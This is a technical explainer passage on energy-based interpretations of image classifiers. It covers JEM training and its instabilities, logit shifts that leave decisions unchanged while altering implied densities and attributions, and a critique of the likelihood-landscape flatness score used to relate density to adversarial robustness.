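| Logits | Probability of class 1 | E(x, class 1) | E(x) | Loss | Density relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
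| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5 | −5.02 | 0.025 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 0.26 | −2 | −3.35 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| (4, 9, 0) | 0.007 | −4 | −9.01 | 5.01 | 54 |

Changing the logits to (2, 3, 0) causes a misclassification mainly by removing evidence for the correct class. The largest logit is now below 5, so the marginal energy rises, the energy gap is −1.68, and the image becomes about one-fifth as probable. Changing them to (4, 9, 0) instead adds evidence for the wrong class. The large new logit lowers the marginal energy, which gives an energy gap of +3.98 and makes the image about 54 times more probable.

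In both attacks, the joint energy of the correct class rises, so the image paired with its true label becomes less probable. An attack can succeed without this rise. Logits of (6, 9, 0) would give the correct class a lower joint energy than it had originally, but the classifier would still choose class 2.

These changes are less than 4 nats, which is tiny by the standards of a density model. In the test by Uesato and colleagues, the PixelCNN scored nearly all ordinary adversarial examples more than 3,500 nats below the average clean image.

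### Fitting the density to images

Ordinary training minimises E(x, y) − E(x). This constrains the difference between the two energies but not the level of either, so it gives natural images no particular reason to have low marginal energy. Grathwohl and his co-authors therefore trained a network for both tasks and called it a joint energy-based model (JEM). Its training objective is the log of the joint density, which splits into two parts:

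log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Maximising log p(y|x) is ordinary classifier training, and maximising log p(x) fits the implied density to the training images. The team also tried splitting the objective into log p(x|y) and log p(y), but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%. They preferred the first split, into log p(y|x) and log p(x), because approximate sampling then introduces errors only in the density part, and the classification part stays exact.

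Sampling is necessary because Z depends on the network's weights θ. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, raising the density of one image means lowering its energy relative to the energies of all other images. The gradient with respect to the weights is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = average over x′ drawn from p of [ ∂E(x′)/∂θ ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ

A training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. If the model's distribution matched the data exactly, the two effects would cancel on average and the density would stop changing.

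To draw images from the model, JEM uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds random noise:

x_{t+1} = x_t − (α/2) ∇_x E(x_t) + noise

In theory, the images come from p(x) if the noise has variance α and α shrinks gradually over an unlimited number of steps. JEM held α at 2 and took 20 steps per training update, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on pixel values between −1 and 1. The correct standard deviation for that step size is 1.41, which is 141 times as large and would obscure the image. JEM's sampler is therefore close to plain gradient descent on the energy, and its images only roughly represent the implied density.

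To save time, the sampler continues from one of 10,000 stored samples in 95% of cases and restarts from random noise in the other 5%. Each SGLD step still takes about as much computation as an update of an ordinary classifier.

Like adversarial training, this procedure follows gradients to produce images for which the network gives poor outputs, then adjusts the weights to correct them. The sampler searches for any image with low energy, whereas PGD searches for an image with high loss within a small distance of a real one.

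### Why training breaks down

The models in the original paper regularly diverged during training. Occasionally the store of samples produced an image with far higher energy than the rest. That image's gradient could be orders of magnitude larger than the others and disrupt the weights. Clipping gradients, clipping energies and discarding unusual images all failed to stabilise training without harming the results. Lowering the learning rate, taking more sampling steps or restarting from a saved copy of the model with different random numbers did work.

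An August 2026 replication suggests that the original training method never became reliable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10, two with SGLD and two with an alternative sampler. All four used 40 gradient evaluations per update from the start, twice the usual number in the original paper. They trained normally until they collapsed, between passes 115 and 132 through the data.

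In the two runs whose final pass was logged, the average marginal energy of the sampled images jumped from about −0.3 to 37 or 38, while that of real images changed by only about 1. This is consistent with a bad image in the store triggering the collapse, but Knopov had not kept the records needed to identify that image.

### What the fitted density was like

On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for the same type of network with ordinary training. Most of the difference arose because Grathwohl and colleagues had removed batch normalisation, a layer that adjusts a network's internal values using the other images in the batch. Removing this layer alone reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 93.6%, so fitting the density accounted for only about 0.7 points of the difference.

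Two standard scores were used to judge JEM's generated images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated and real images using another network's features, and lower is better. JEM scored 38.4, compared with about 25 for two dedicated image generators of the time. The Inception Score measures how recognisable and varied the images are according to another classifier, and higher is better. JEM's 8.76 was comparable to the generators' 8.59 and 8.91, but it was based on only the tenth of its samples with the highest class probabilities. Without this selection, the score was 7.82.

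The 100 most probable generated images under the fitted density were all cars. Within each class, the most probable images had a centred object on a white background, and the least probable had colourful backgrounds. The density may therefore have largely measured visual simplicity.

Another test was whether CIFAR-10 images had higher density than images from another dataset, a comparison that many density models fail. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image has higher density than a random image from the other dataset. Random guessing gives 0.5. Against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a density model called Glow scored 0.05 and JEM scored 0.67, which means JEM still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly.

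Even that result depended on the training run. Knopov measured the density at seven points in each of two SGLD runs. In 8 of the 14 measurements, house numbers had lower average energy than CIFAR-10 images, so the model assigned them higher density. The AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.61, and in one run the ranking reversed several times. Accuracy hardly changed over the same period, so it can't be used to judge the quality of the density.

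### What later versions changed

Yang and Ji (2021) found in *JEM++* that the original model, JEM, regularly diverged before 60 passes through the data and produced images with extreme pixel values when it did. They limited how far each sampling step could move a pixel. They also replaced the random-noise starting points with draws from normal distributions fitted to the training images of each class. Because these starting points resembled real images more closely, batch normalisation became usable again. JEM++ reached 93.5% accuracy and was about 1.5 times as fast as JEM, but its FID of 37.1 was barely better.

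Image classifiers usually train on randomly shifted copies of each picture, with blank padding at the edges. JEM fitted its density to these copies too, so it learned to produce padding. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, kept the shifted copies for classification but fitted the density to the original images. This change alone greatly improved image quality, reducing the FID from 37.1 to 12.9.

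The full method, SADA-JEM, adds sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reached 96.0% accuracy and an FID of 11.4 with ten sampling steps, and 95.5% and 9.41 with five. The plots of its smoother "energy landscape" show how energy changes with the weights, so they are not direct evidence about the density account, which concerns how energy changes with the image.

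SADA-JEM also sets the sampling noise to zero, so the procedure only descends the energy from a partly random starting point. Running it for more steps would not make it a correct sampler. More steps also made the images worse, with the FID rising to 13.1 at twenty steps.

*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes a training method that does not diverge and also improves accuracy. The paper attributes the accuracy gain to the training method rather than to the generative part of the model. So when a JEM classifies better, fitting the density may not be the reason.

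Sampling remains the main obstacle. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes it as a bottleneck for JEM and rates JEM's images below those of dedicated generators. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions either keep the sampling loop or train a separate generator to replace it. The paper also reports that nearly all tests of JEMs have used images.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, avoided the instability by training the energy to separate real images from images generated with PGD, using a loss that limits the influence of extreme energies. The method works on ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels and generates images comparable in quality to those from strong dedicated generators.

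However, the model no longer learns the full density. At the theoretical optimum, every natural image has a marginal energy of zero. The energy can then indicate whether an image lies in the region where natural images occur, but not which of two natural images is more probable. A model can therefore generate good images without fitting the density well.

### Robustness under stronger tests

Grathwohl and his co-authors expected a fitted density to help against attacks for much the same reason as Song and colleagues, which is that a model is likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. They also ran a few sampling steps on each input before classifying it, hoping to move adversarial examples back to more probable images. This is a form of purification that uses the classifier itself as the density model.

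They tested JEM with zero, one and ten such steps. Their PGD attack had access to gradients through the sampling steps and averaged over five random runs. JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier even without purification, and each increase in the number of steps made it more robust. At many perturbation budgets it was still less robust than adversarially trained networks. They reported the results as curves based on only 300 test images, so a robust accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about six points.

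JEM showed little of this robustness in later tests. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 7.28% under PGD and 4.28% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network without any defence scored 0.06% and 0%. Nine adversarially trained networks in the same study scored between 50% and 56% under AutoAttack, close to the RobustBench average at 8/255.

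Later versions of JEM with better densities are not consistently more robust, which is evidence against the idea that JEM offered little protection only because its density was poor. Jiang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 41.06% under AutoAttack for JEM++, whose FID is almost the same as JEM's. Another JEM variant had a much better FID of 17.38 but a lower robust accuracy of 29.63%. These tests were not adapted to the individual models, so the true accuracies may be lower. Jiang and colleagues' own hybrid scored 66.30%, but it includes adversarial training, so its robustness can't all be attributed to the fitted density.

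SADA-JEM provides similar evidence. Its density separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers far better than JEM's did, with an AUROC of 0.91 at five sampling steps and 0.98 at twenty. But Yang and colleagues found that it was only about as robust as JEM under PGD, and that more sampling steps made it considerably less robust. Jiang and colleagues instead found it much more robust than JEM under PGD (43.64% against 7.28%), so the size of any overall improvement is uncertain.

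Yang and colleagues cite a possible explanation for why extra steps do harm. More steps produce samples closer to real images, and training then raises the energy at those samples, so the energy rises more steeply around the real images. If this is correct, a density can become better at recognising natural images while becoming less flat around them.

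## Whether an ordinary classifier's implied density means anything

JEM's training fits the implied density to images, with mixed success. Ordinary training doesn't fit this density, but the same formula gives one for any classifier. Lin and colleagues' account depends on that density being meaningful.

### One classifier, any density

Take any function g that assigns one number to each image, and add it to every logit:

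f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit is called a logit shift. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the shift leaves every class probability, the cross-entropy loss and every decision unchanged. But it multiplies the implied density by exp(g(x)) and adds ∇g(x) to the gradient of the log density.

Suppose that two neighbouring images both have logits (5, 1, 0), so their implied densities are equal. Adding a function g to every logit, with g = 10 at the first image and 0 at the second, changes the first image's logits to (15, 11, 10) but leaves its class probabilities the same. Its marginal energy falls from −5.02 to −15.02, which makes its implied density about 22,000 times its neighbour's. With g = −10 at the first image, its implied density would be about 1/22,000 of its neighbour's.

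The shift can produce any density q that is positive everywhere. Setting g(x) = log q(x) + E(x) makes the new logits log q(x) + log p(k|x), and the implied density is then exactly q. The same classifier could therefore imply the true distribution of images, or one in which television static is the most probable image. Grathwohl and colleagues called this an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits, and JEM uses it to fit a density while keeping the classifier.

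A classifier's predictions therefore don't determine which of two images is more probable. The shift also doesn't affect attacks that use the loss or the labels, so measurements of the implied density, including its flatness, can change while robustness stays the same.

### What training does to the shared level of the logits

Nobody adds arbitrary functions to the logits in practice. The density of a real network could still be informative if its architecture and training happened to favour a sensible shift. To see what they favour, it helps to split the log of the summed exponentials into two parts, where f̄(x) is the average of the K logits:

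log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = f̄(x) − (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)

The class probabilities determine the second part, which is smallest when all classes are equally probable and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. Adding the same constant to every logit changes only the first part. For the logits (5, 1, 0), the two parts are 2 and 3.02, and adding 10 to each logit raises the first to 12 and leaves the second at 3.02.

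Training puts no direct pressure on the average logit. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k is p(k|x), minus 1 if k is the correct class, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, with one weight vector per class. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Grokking or Glitching?* that, under gradient descent in exact arithmetic, the average of these vectors therefore stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, which makes all weights slightly smaller at each step.

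If the average weight vector reaches zero, the average logit is the same for every image, and the implied density depends only on the class probabilities. The density then measures a kind of confidence, so an image that the classifier labels confidently would count as probable even if a camera would rarely produce it.

Once the correct class's logit leads the others by about 16, standard 32-bit code rounds the loss's derivative with respect to that logit to zero but keeps the small derivatives for the other classes. The derivatives then no longer sum to zero, so the average weight vector starts to drift. Liu and colleagues trained networks for a very long time without weight decay and found that this drift could make even the correct class's logit strongly negative. The drift made the loss jump suddenly in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four types of network, though not with a ResNet.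 Forcing the derivatives to sum to zero removed the jumps.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) confirmed the fault and corrected it by computing the loss only from differences between logits. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error begins at a lead of only about 5.5. Classifiers trained for a normal length of time with weight decay may show little of this drift, but where it does occur, rounding produces part of the implied density.

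### Gradients that can show any picture

A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to compute the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the image and treat the pixels with the largest gradient values as the important ones. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that a logit shift can give these gradients any structure. For example, adding g(x) = a · x to every logit, where a is any picture, adds a to the gradient of every class for every image without changing the classifier's decisions.

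The gradient of the loss doesn't change under a shift, but it has a related weakness. Adding a low-amplitude, high-frequency wave to the loss can change the gradient a lot while barely changing the loss.

Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that this might be because the implied density of each class is close to the true one. If all classes are equally common, exp(f_i(x)) is the implied density of images of class i, up to a constant factor, so the logit gradient is the gradient of the log of that density.

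To test this, they needed a way to improve or worsen the match. They used score matching, which trains a model so that the gradient of its log density agrees with that of the data. The true gradient is unknown, but a standard result shows that minimising the squared difference is equivalent to minimising

average over real images of [ trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½ ‖∇ log p(x)‖² ]

The first term is low if the log density curves downwards around real images, as it does at a peak. The second is low if the density is nearly flat at the images themselves. Neither term involves Z. The trace is expensive to compute in thousands of dimensions, so they estimated it from the average change in the logit after adding a little random noise v:

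trace ≈ (2/σ²) · average of [ f_i(x + v) − f_i(x) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Score matching was unstable on its own, because a model can reduce the objective without limit by placing ever sharper peaks on the training images. So they added a small penalty on the square of the trace.

They trained four 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. One was trained normally and one with score matching. A third used "anti-score-matching", which rewards a high trace and so worsens the match. The fourth used only a penalty on the size of the logit gradient. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, used gradient ascent to raise the logit of a chosen class, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised that class in the result.

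| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy. When the team replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean value, accuracy fell least for these two networks and most for the anti-score-matched one. The last two networks' gradients also identified pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

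These results fit the hypothesis, but they have another possible explanation. Score matching and its opposite both act directly on the shape of the logits around each image, so they could change the gradients even if the density had no effect. The gradient penalty, which lacks the term that puts real images at peaks, produced more recognisable images than score matching did. Among score-matched networks with accuracy above 70%, the share of recognised images also varied with the settings, from 40.72% to 85.64%, with no steady trend as score matching became stronger.

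Srinivas and Fleuret also added random noise to images and computed how much the implied density of the class changed. On average, the ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. This is an average of ratios, so a few images with very large increases could dominate it. Still, the comparison is easy, and the PixelCNN of Song and colleagues ranked the two correctly for almost every image. Score matching and the gradient penalty both improved the result. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why ordinary training would match the density to the data.

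### A heatmap that moves to the corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied a logit shift to a VGG19 network already trained on ImageNet. They increased each logit by ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left position of the network's final pooling layer. They used Grad-CAM, which turns the gradients of a class's score at a late layer into a heatmap of the regions that mattered.

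The altered network gave the same class probabilities as the original. But Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the class probabilities didn't change.

More training would not undo the alteration, because the loss has zero gradient with respect to the added term. If the altered network and the original started from the same initial weights, they would end training with the same weights. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could tamper with a shared model this way without changing its predictions, and that a similar effect might also arise by accident.

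The same alteration changes the implied density by making images with strong activations in the top-left corner more probable, and no amount of labelled data can correct this. The experiment shows that an ordinary architecture can contain a large and arbitrary shift, but not that training tends to produce one.

### Energy as a warning sign for unfamiliar images

The best practical evidence that the implied density means something comes from detecting images unlike the training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed flagging an image as unfamiliar if its marginal energy is above a threshold. The method works on ordinarily trained classifiers. Its justification is that minimising the cross-entropy loss lowers the energy of familiar images.

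This is true for images that the classifier gets right. If a small step down the loss acted directly on the logits, it would change the log implied density in proportion to

p(y|x) − Σ_k p(k|x)²

A small gradient step on the logits raises the image's unnormalized log-density if the correct class y has the highest probability and the classifier is not yet certain. For the logits (5, 1, 0), the initial rate of change is about 0.02 if the first class is correct and about −0.93 if the second is, so correcting a confident mistake initially makes the image less probable. Ordinary training includes no unfamiliar images, so the loss doesn't constrain their energy.

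Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, compared the energy with a simpler detector of unfamiliar images, the classifier's highest class probability. They used a ResNet trained on ImageNet and two kinds of unfamiliar images. The "far" images came from three collections that differ clearly from ImageNet, and the "near" images were much more similar to it. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

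| Detector | Far images | Near images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Energy | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| ASH | 0.945 | 0.834 |
| INK | 0.968 | 0.864 |

The energy detected far images better than the highest class probability did, but was no better on near ones. If the average logit is nearly constant, the energy is a function of all the class probabilities, so it could do better just by using more of them, without measuring how common an image is. ASH, which adjusts the network's internal activations by a heuristic rule and has no interpretation as a likelihood, beat the energy on both kinds of image. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a score is a density.

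Burapacheep and Li also proved that the energy need not track the likelihood. Their method, INK, restricts the shift by giving all feature vectors and class vectors a length of 1. If the features of each class cluster around a central direction, with the same spread for every class, then the log of the summed exponentials equals the log density of the features, up to a constant. INK requires a specially trained network, and it gives a density over the network's features instead of over images. That density is also an assumption of the model, and training on labels doesn't check whether real features follow it.

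### Recognisable images from robust classifiers

If a classifier's logits contain a density, searching for points where that density is high should generate images. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that this works in a basic way with robust classifiers. They started from an input and repeatedly changed it to increase the score of a chosen class.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) used a measure of visual similarity to compare the input gradients of classifiers with the log-density gradients of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level of robustness, then fell along with accuracy. The gradients of ordinary networks looked quite different from the diffusion model's.

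Their explanation separates two kinds of noise. One moves an image in directions in which natural images vary, and the other moves it away from natural images altogether. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to the second kind than to the first. Moderately robust networks were about as sensitive to the first kind as ordinary networks, but less sensitive to the second. The paper proves that, for very small noise, low sensitivity to the second kind is equivalent to having gradients that point along the directions of natural variation.

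Robust classifiers have therefore learned something about what images look like, but this doesn't establish that their implied density is accurate. The paper defines a classifier by its class probabilities, and a logit shift doesn't affect the gradients of those probabilities. An ideal classifier's gradients should also leave out anything irrelevant to the label, such as the background behind a cat or a dog, while the gradient of a density over whole images has to include it. In one experiment, the team added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. Sensitivity to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much lower in a robust network than in an ordinary one. This lower sensitivity is useful in a classifier, but a density model would have to account for the letter too.

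Adversarial training leaves the density just as undetermined as ordinary training does. The attacks used in training follow the gradient of the loss, which stays the same when the logits are shifted, so the shifted network has the same loss on the same adversarial examples. This contradicts the claim in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks depend on those gradients.

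The generated images also depend on how the search for them is run, and some of their realism may come from its starting points rather than from the classifier. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found that robust classifiers have to trade image quality against variety. They improved both by choosing starting points based on the main ways images of each class vary, and by using the energy to guide the search and decide when to stop. The results were competitive with those of models trained both to classify and to generate.

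### Recent comparisons with real image statistics

Networks without adversarial training can also produce recognisable images if the optimisation method is changed. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP models, which match images with text descriptions and are not softmax classifiers. Adjusting pixels directly to match a description produced noise-like patterns that fitted it almost perfectly. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to the full 224 × 224 grid, and optimised all the layers at once. With small random shifts and noise added during the search, this produced coherent pictures of volcanoes and winter streets after 100 steps.

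In a generated picture, detail grew weaker as it got finer, at about the rate typical of photographs. Much of this match comes from the layered construction, since the same kind of network produced noise without it. Treating CLIP's matching score as a log density would make the noise patterns highly probable. The network can recognise a volcano and still not distinguish a photograph of one from a meaningless pattern with the same score.

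*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tested four kinds of density estimator built on trained networks, including diffusion models and estimators that use a network's learned features. All of them assigned higher density to visually simple images. They still did so after the models were retrained on only the least probable tenth of the training images, or even on the single least probable one. A model's density ranking may therefore depend little on how common similar images were in its training data.

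Sums of exponentiated logits are not among the four, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary classifiers also assign higher density to simpler images. It is consistent with JEM's most probable images, which have plain white backgrounds. If ordinary classifiers do assign higher density to simpler images, an attack could lower the implied density merely because the perturbation made the image more complicated.

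## Drawing the likelihood landscape and measuring its flatness

The density account's third claim is that the implied density changes less around a test image for a robust classifier than for an ordinary one. This claim can be tested even if the density is a poor match for real images, because it concerns only how much the density changes near the image. Lin and colleagues measured the change by plotting the density around single images and by computing one flatness score for each classifier.

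### The plotting procedure

The likelihood landscape of an image is the change in log implied density as the image moves away from its original position. Lin and colleagues drew a slice of it around a clean image x in three steps:

1. Choose a random direction d that moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, and a second such direction d⊥ at right angles to it. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means that the two directions have the same sign in exactly half of the 3,072 coordinates.
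2. Step over a grid of points x′ = x + ε₁d + ε₂d⊥, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the distances moved along each direction.
3. Run the classifier at each point and plot the change in log density:

Δ log p(x′) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x′)) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The unknown constant Z cancels, so the plot needs only the logits. The clean image is at the centre, at height zero.

A square plot can extend beyond the perturbation budget. At the corner where ε₁ and ε₂ are both 8/255, half of the colour values change by 16/255 and the rest don't change. Only the diamond where |ε₁| + |ε₂| is at most 8/255 lies within the budget.

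Equation 3, as printed in the paper, omits both logarithms and subtracts one sum of exponentials from the other. Suppose the logits change from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0), so the sum of exponentials falls from 152.1 to 28.5. The correct change in log density is −1.68, but the printed formula gives about −124. Adding a constant to every logit also changes the printed formula's result, but not the correct value. For example, adding 10 turns −124 into about −2.7 million.

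This is probably a misprint, since the paper's formulas for the log density and its gradient both include the logarithm. If the plotting code had the same error, the plots would exaggerate the changes for networks with large logits.

### What the plots and histograms show

Most of the plots are for DDNet, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues trained it in three ways: normally, with adversarial training against ten-step PGD, and with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises how fast the logits change with the input.

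Small random perturbations of a test image considerably lowered its density under the ordinary network. In the two defended networks, the perturbed images had about the same density as the clean one. The landscape also became flatter as the defence became stronger, both when the adversarial training budget rose from 2/255 to 6/255 and when the Jacobian penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The paper shows only a handful of images, including one for a ResNet, but reports the same trend for many.

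The ordinary network was not trained on the test images, yet it assigned them higher density than their close neighbours. Lin and colleagues suspected a bias in the dataset, perhaps traces of JPEG compression or colour fringing from camera lenses, but did not settle on a cause.

They also drew histograms of log density for all clean test images and for randomly perturbed images near them. The two histograms overlapped more for the defended networks than for the ordinary one. Stronger defences gave the clean images a longer tail of low densities.

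Because each network has its own Z, we can only compare the densities of clean and perturbed images within the same network. A smaller gap between them doesn't establish the paper's statement that defences raise the density around images, because lowering the density of the clean images would also close the gap. The paper describes the histograms as showing that defences tend to lower the density of clean images relative to perturbed ones.

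The paper also cites the ordinary network's histogram as evidence that adversarial examples exploit the drop in density. But the histogram contains only random perturbations, so it gives no information about where adversarial examples lie.

Other results suggest the drop may not be general. In Srinivas and Fleuret's noise test, the ordinary network's density rose on average. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, drew a similar two-direction plot for the joint energy of the correct class. When a classifier is confident and correct, the joint energy nearly equals the marginal energy, so close to the image their plot should resemble those of Lin and colleagues.

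The plots by Zhu and colleagues only partly match those of Lin and colleagues. In both, the adversarially trained classifier had a smoother landscape than the ordinary one. But in Zhu and colleagues' plots, the ordinary classifier's lowest energy was off to one side of the real image, so the image was not at a peak of density. Zhu and colleagues plotted only one image, and the difference may come from that image or from the network, which is a reason to give the histograms more weight than any one plot.

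### What a two-dimensional slice can hide

Each plot covers two of the 3,072 dimensions. On average, two random directions capture only 2/3,072 of a gradient's squared length, or about 2.6% of its length. The density could therefore fall steeply in some direction while the plot looks almost flat.

Close to the image, the log density is roughly linear, so its gradient g determines the size of this effect. Changing every input value by ε with random signs typically changes the log density by ε times the Euclidean length of g. If the signs all match those of g, the log density rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. This rise can be up to √3,072, or about 55, times as large as the typical random change, as with the linear score in the background section.

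Zhu and colleagues call random noise a "blind" adversarial direction because it can raise the energy, but only inefficiently. They trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images and used them to generate pictures. The objects were hard to recognise when the training noise was 8/255, and the cars, birds and ships were clearly recognisable only at 24/255.

A random slice is useful for showing how a classifier responds to noise, but it is a poor guide to the worst case. When Lin and colleagues replaced one of the random directions with an FGSM direction, the defences looked much less alike.

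### How this differs from a plot of the loss

Researchers were plotting the loss around an image before Lin and colleagues plotted the density, and they still do. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, plots a ResNet's cross-entropy loss along the loss gradient and one random direction. It uses the flatter loss surface that its method produces as evidence of robustness.

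The two kinds of plot can look alike, but one shows the loss, E(x, y) − E(x), and the other shows the log implied density, which is −E(x) minus a constant. The table shows three changes to the logits (5, 1, 0), where the first class is correct.

| New logits | Change in log density | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, −3) | −3.00 | 0 |
| (1, 5, 0) | 0 | +4.00 |
| (2, 3, 0) | −1.68 | +1.32 |

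In the first row, every logit falls by 3. The class probabilities stay the same, so a loss plot would be flat even though the image becomes about one-twentieth as probable. In the second row, the first two classes swap logits. The classifier is now confidently wrong, but a density plot would show no change.

### The approximate mass score

To replace visual judgement with a number, Lin and colleagues borrowed the approximate mass score from Grathwohl and colleagues. It is minus the length of the gradient of the log implied density:

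s(x) = −‖∇_x log p(x)‖ = −‖Σ_k p(k|x) ∇_x f_k(x)‖

The score is never positive. A score of zero means the density is flat at that point to first order, and a more negative score means a steeper slope.

Suppose an image has only two coordinates and the logits are again (5, 1, 0). Let the gradients of the three logits be (2, 1), (−10, 4) and (0, −3). Averaging them with the class probabilities as weights gives the gradient of the log density:

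0.976 × (2, 1) + 0.018 × (−10, 4) + 0.007 × (0, −3) ≈ (1.77, 1.03)

Its length is 2.05, so the score is −2.05.

Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the score for a different purpose, detecting images unlike the training data. They argued that a point can have high density and still be atypical if the density around it is very low. The density should then change quickly near the point, making the score strongly negative.

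For JEM, the score distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets better than the density itself did. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.83 against house numbers and from 0.67 to 0.82 against CIFAR-100 images. The score was unreliable for the density model Glow, with an AUROC of 0.95 against house numbers but only 0.29 against photographs of celebrities.

Their argument also fails for the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. The gradient of its log density at x is −x, so the score is minus the distance from the centre. A typical sample scores about −55, while the centre, where practically no samples fall, has the highest possible score, 0. The score therefore measures local flatness, as Lin and colleagues intended, but it does not necessarily indicate whether an image is typical.

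### From one image to a whole classifier

The score at a single point can miss a sharp peak, because the gradient is zero at the very top. Lin and colleagues therefore computed it at every point of the grid N_j(x) around each image, for n random pairs of directions, and then averaged over N test images:

φ(x) = (1/n) Σ_j Σ_{x′ in N_j(x)} s(x′)

Φ = (1/N) Σ_i φ(x_i)

Φ is the classifier's flatness score. Like the scores it adds up, it is never positive, and a value nearer zero means a flatter landscape. The paper's introduction and results tables follow this convention and associate stronger defences with higher Φ. However, two sentences in the body say that stronger or more robust networks have a lower score, which would mean a steeper landscape. These sentences presumably refer to the score's absolute value.

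Φ averages over directions and images but sums over grid points, so its size depends on the grid, and values from different grids can't be compared. The paper doesn't state the number of grid points or the distance between them, so readers can't convert its Φ values into average gradients. For example, the undefended DDNet had a Φ of −13,035.5 on CIFAR-10, which would correspond to an average gradient length of about 108 on an 11 × 11 grid and about 30 on a 21 × 21 grid.

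Φ also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. If they run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, every gradient is half as long, and Φ is half as large for the same grid of images.

### Flatness and robustness within each defence

Lin and colleagues next checked whether Φ is related to robust accuracy. They trained DDNet on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at increasing perturbation budgets, and separately with Jacobian penalties of increasing strength. In both series, Φ moved towards zero and robust accuracy rose as the defence became stronger. They showed this in two plots and did not report a correlation coefficient.

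This supports the claim that robust classifiers have a flatter density, but only within each type of defence. The networks in a series differ mainly in one setting, so anything else that rises or falls steadily with that setting, such as the classifier's confidence, would also correlate with robust accuracy. Comparing different defences is a harder test, and in that comparison the flattest network was not the most robust.

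The paper also used a weak attack on CIFAR-10, which it describes as PGD with five steps and a budget of 8/255. More steps would probably have lowered the robust accuracies, as they did for the network of Mądry and colleagues. This alone would not reverse the trend unless the stronger defences had unusually large weaknesses that the five-step attack missed.

### Dividing every logit by ten

A measure that helps explain robustness should not change when the classifier's decisions stay the same. But adding the same function of the image to every logit can change Φ arbitrarily without changing any decision. Dividing the logits by a positive constant is an even simpler way to change Φ while keeping the decisions the same.

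Dividing every logit by ten doesn't change their order, so the classifier labels every image as before, and its adversarial examples and true robust accuracy stay the same. But each logit's gradient becomes ten times shorter. In the two-coordinate example, the logits become (0.5, 0.1, 0) and the score goes from −2.05 to −0.22. The score shrinks in magnitude by a factor of about nine rather than ten because the class probabilities also change, which gives more weight to the gradients of the other two logits. If the classifier were still confident after the division, the factor would be almost exactly ten.

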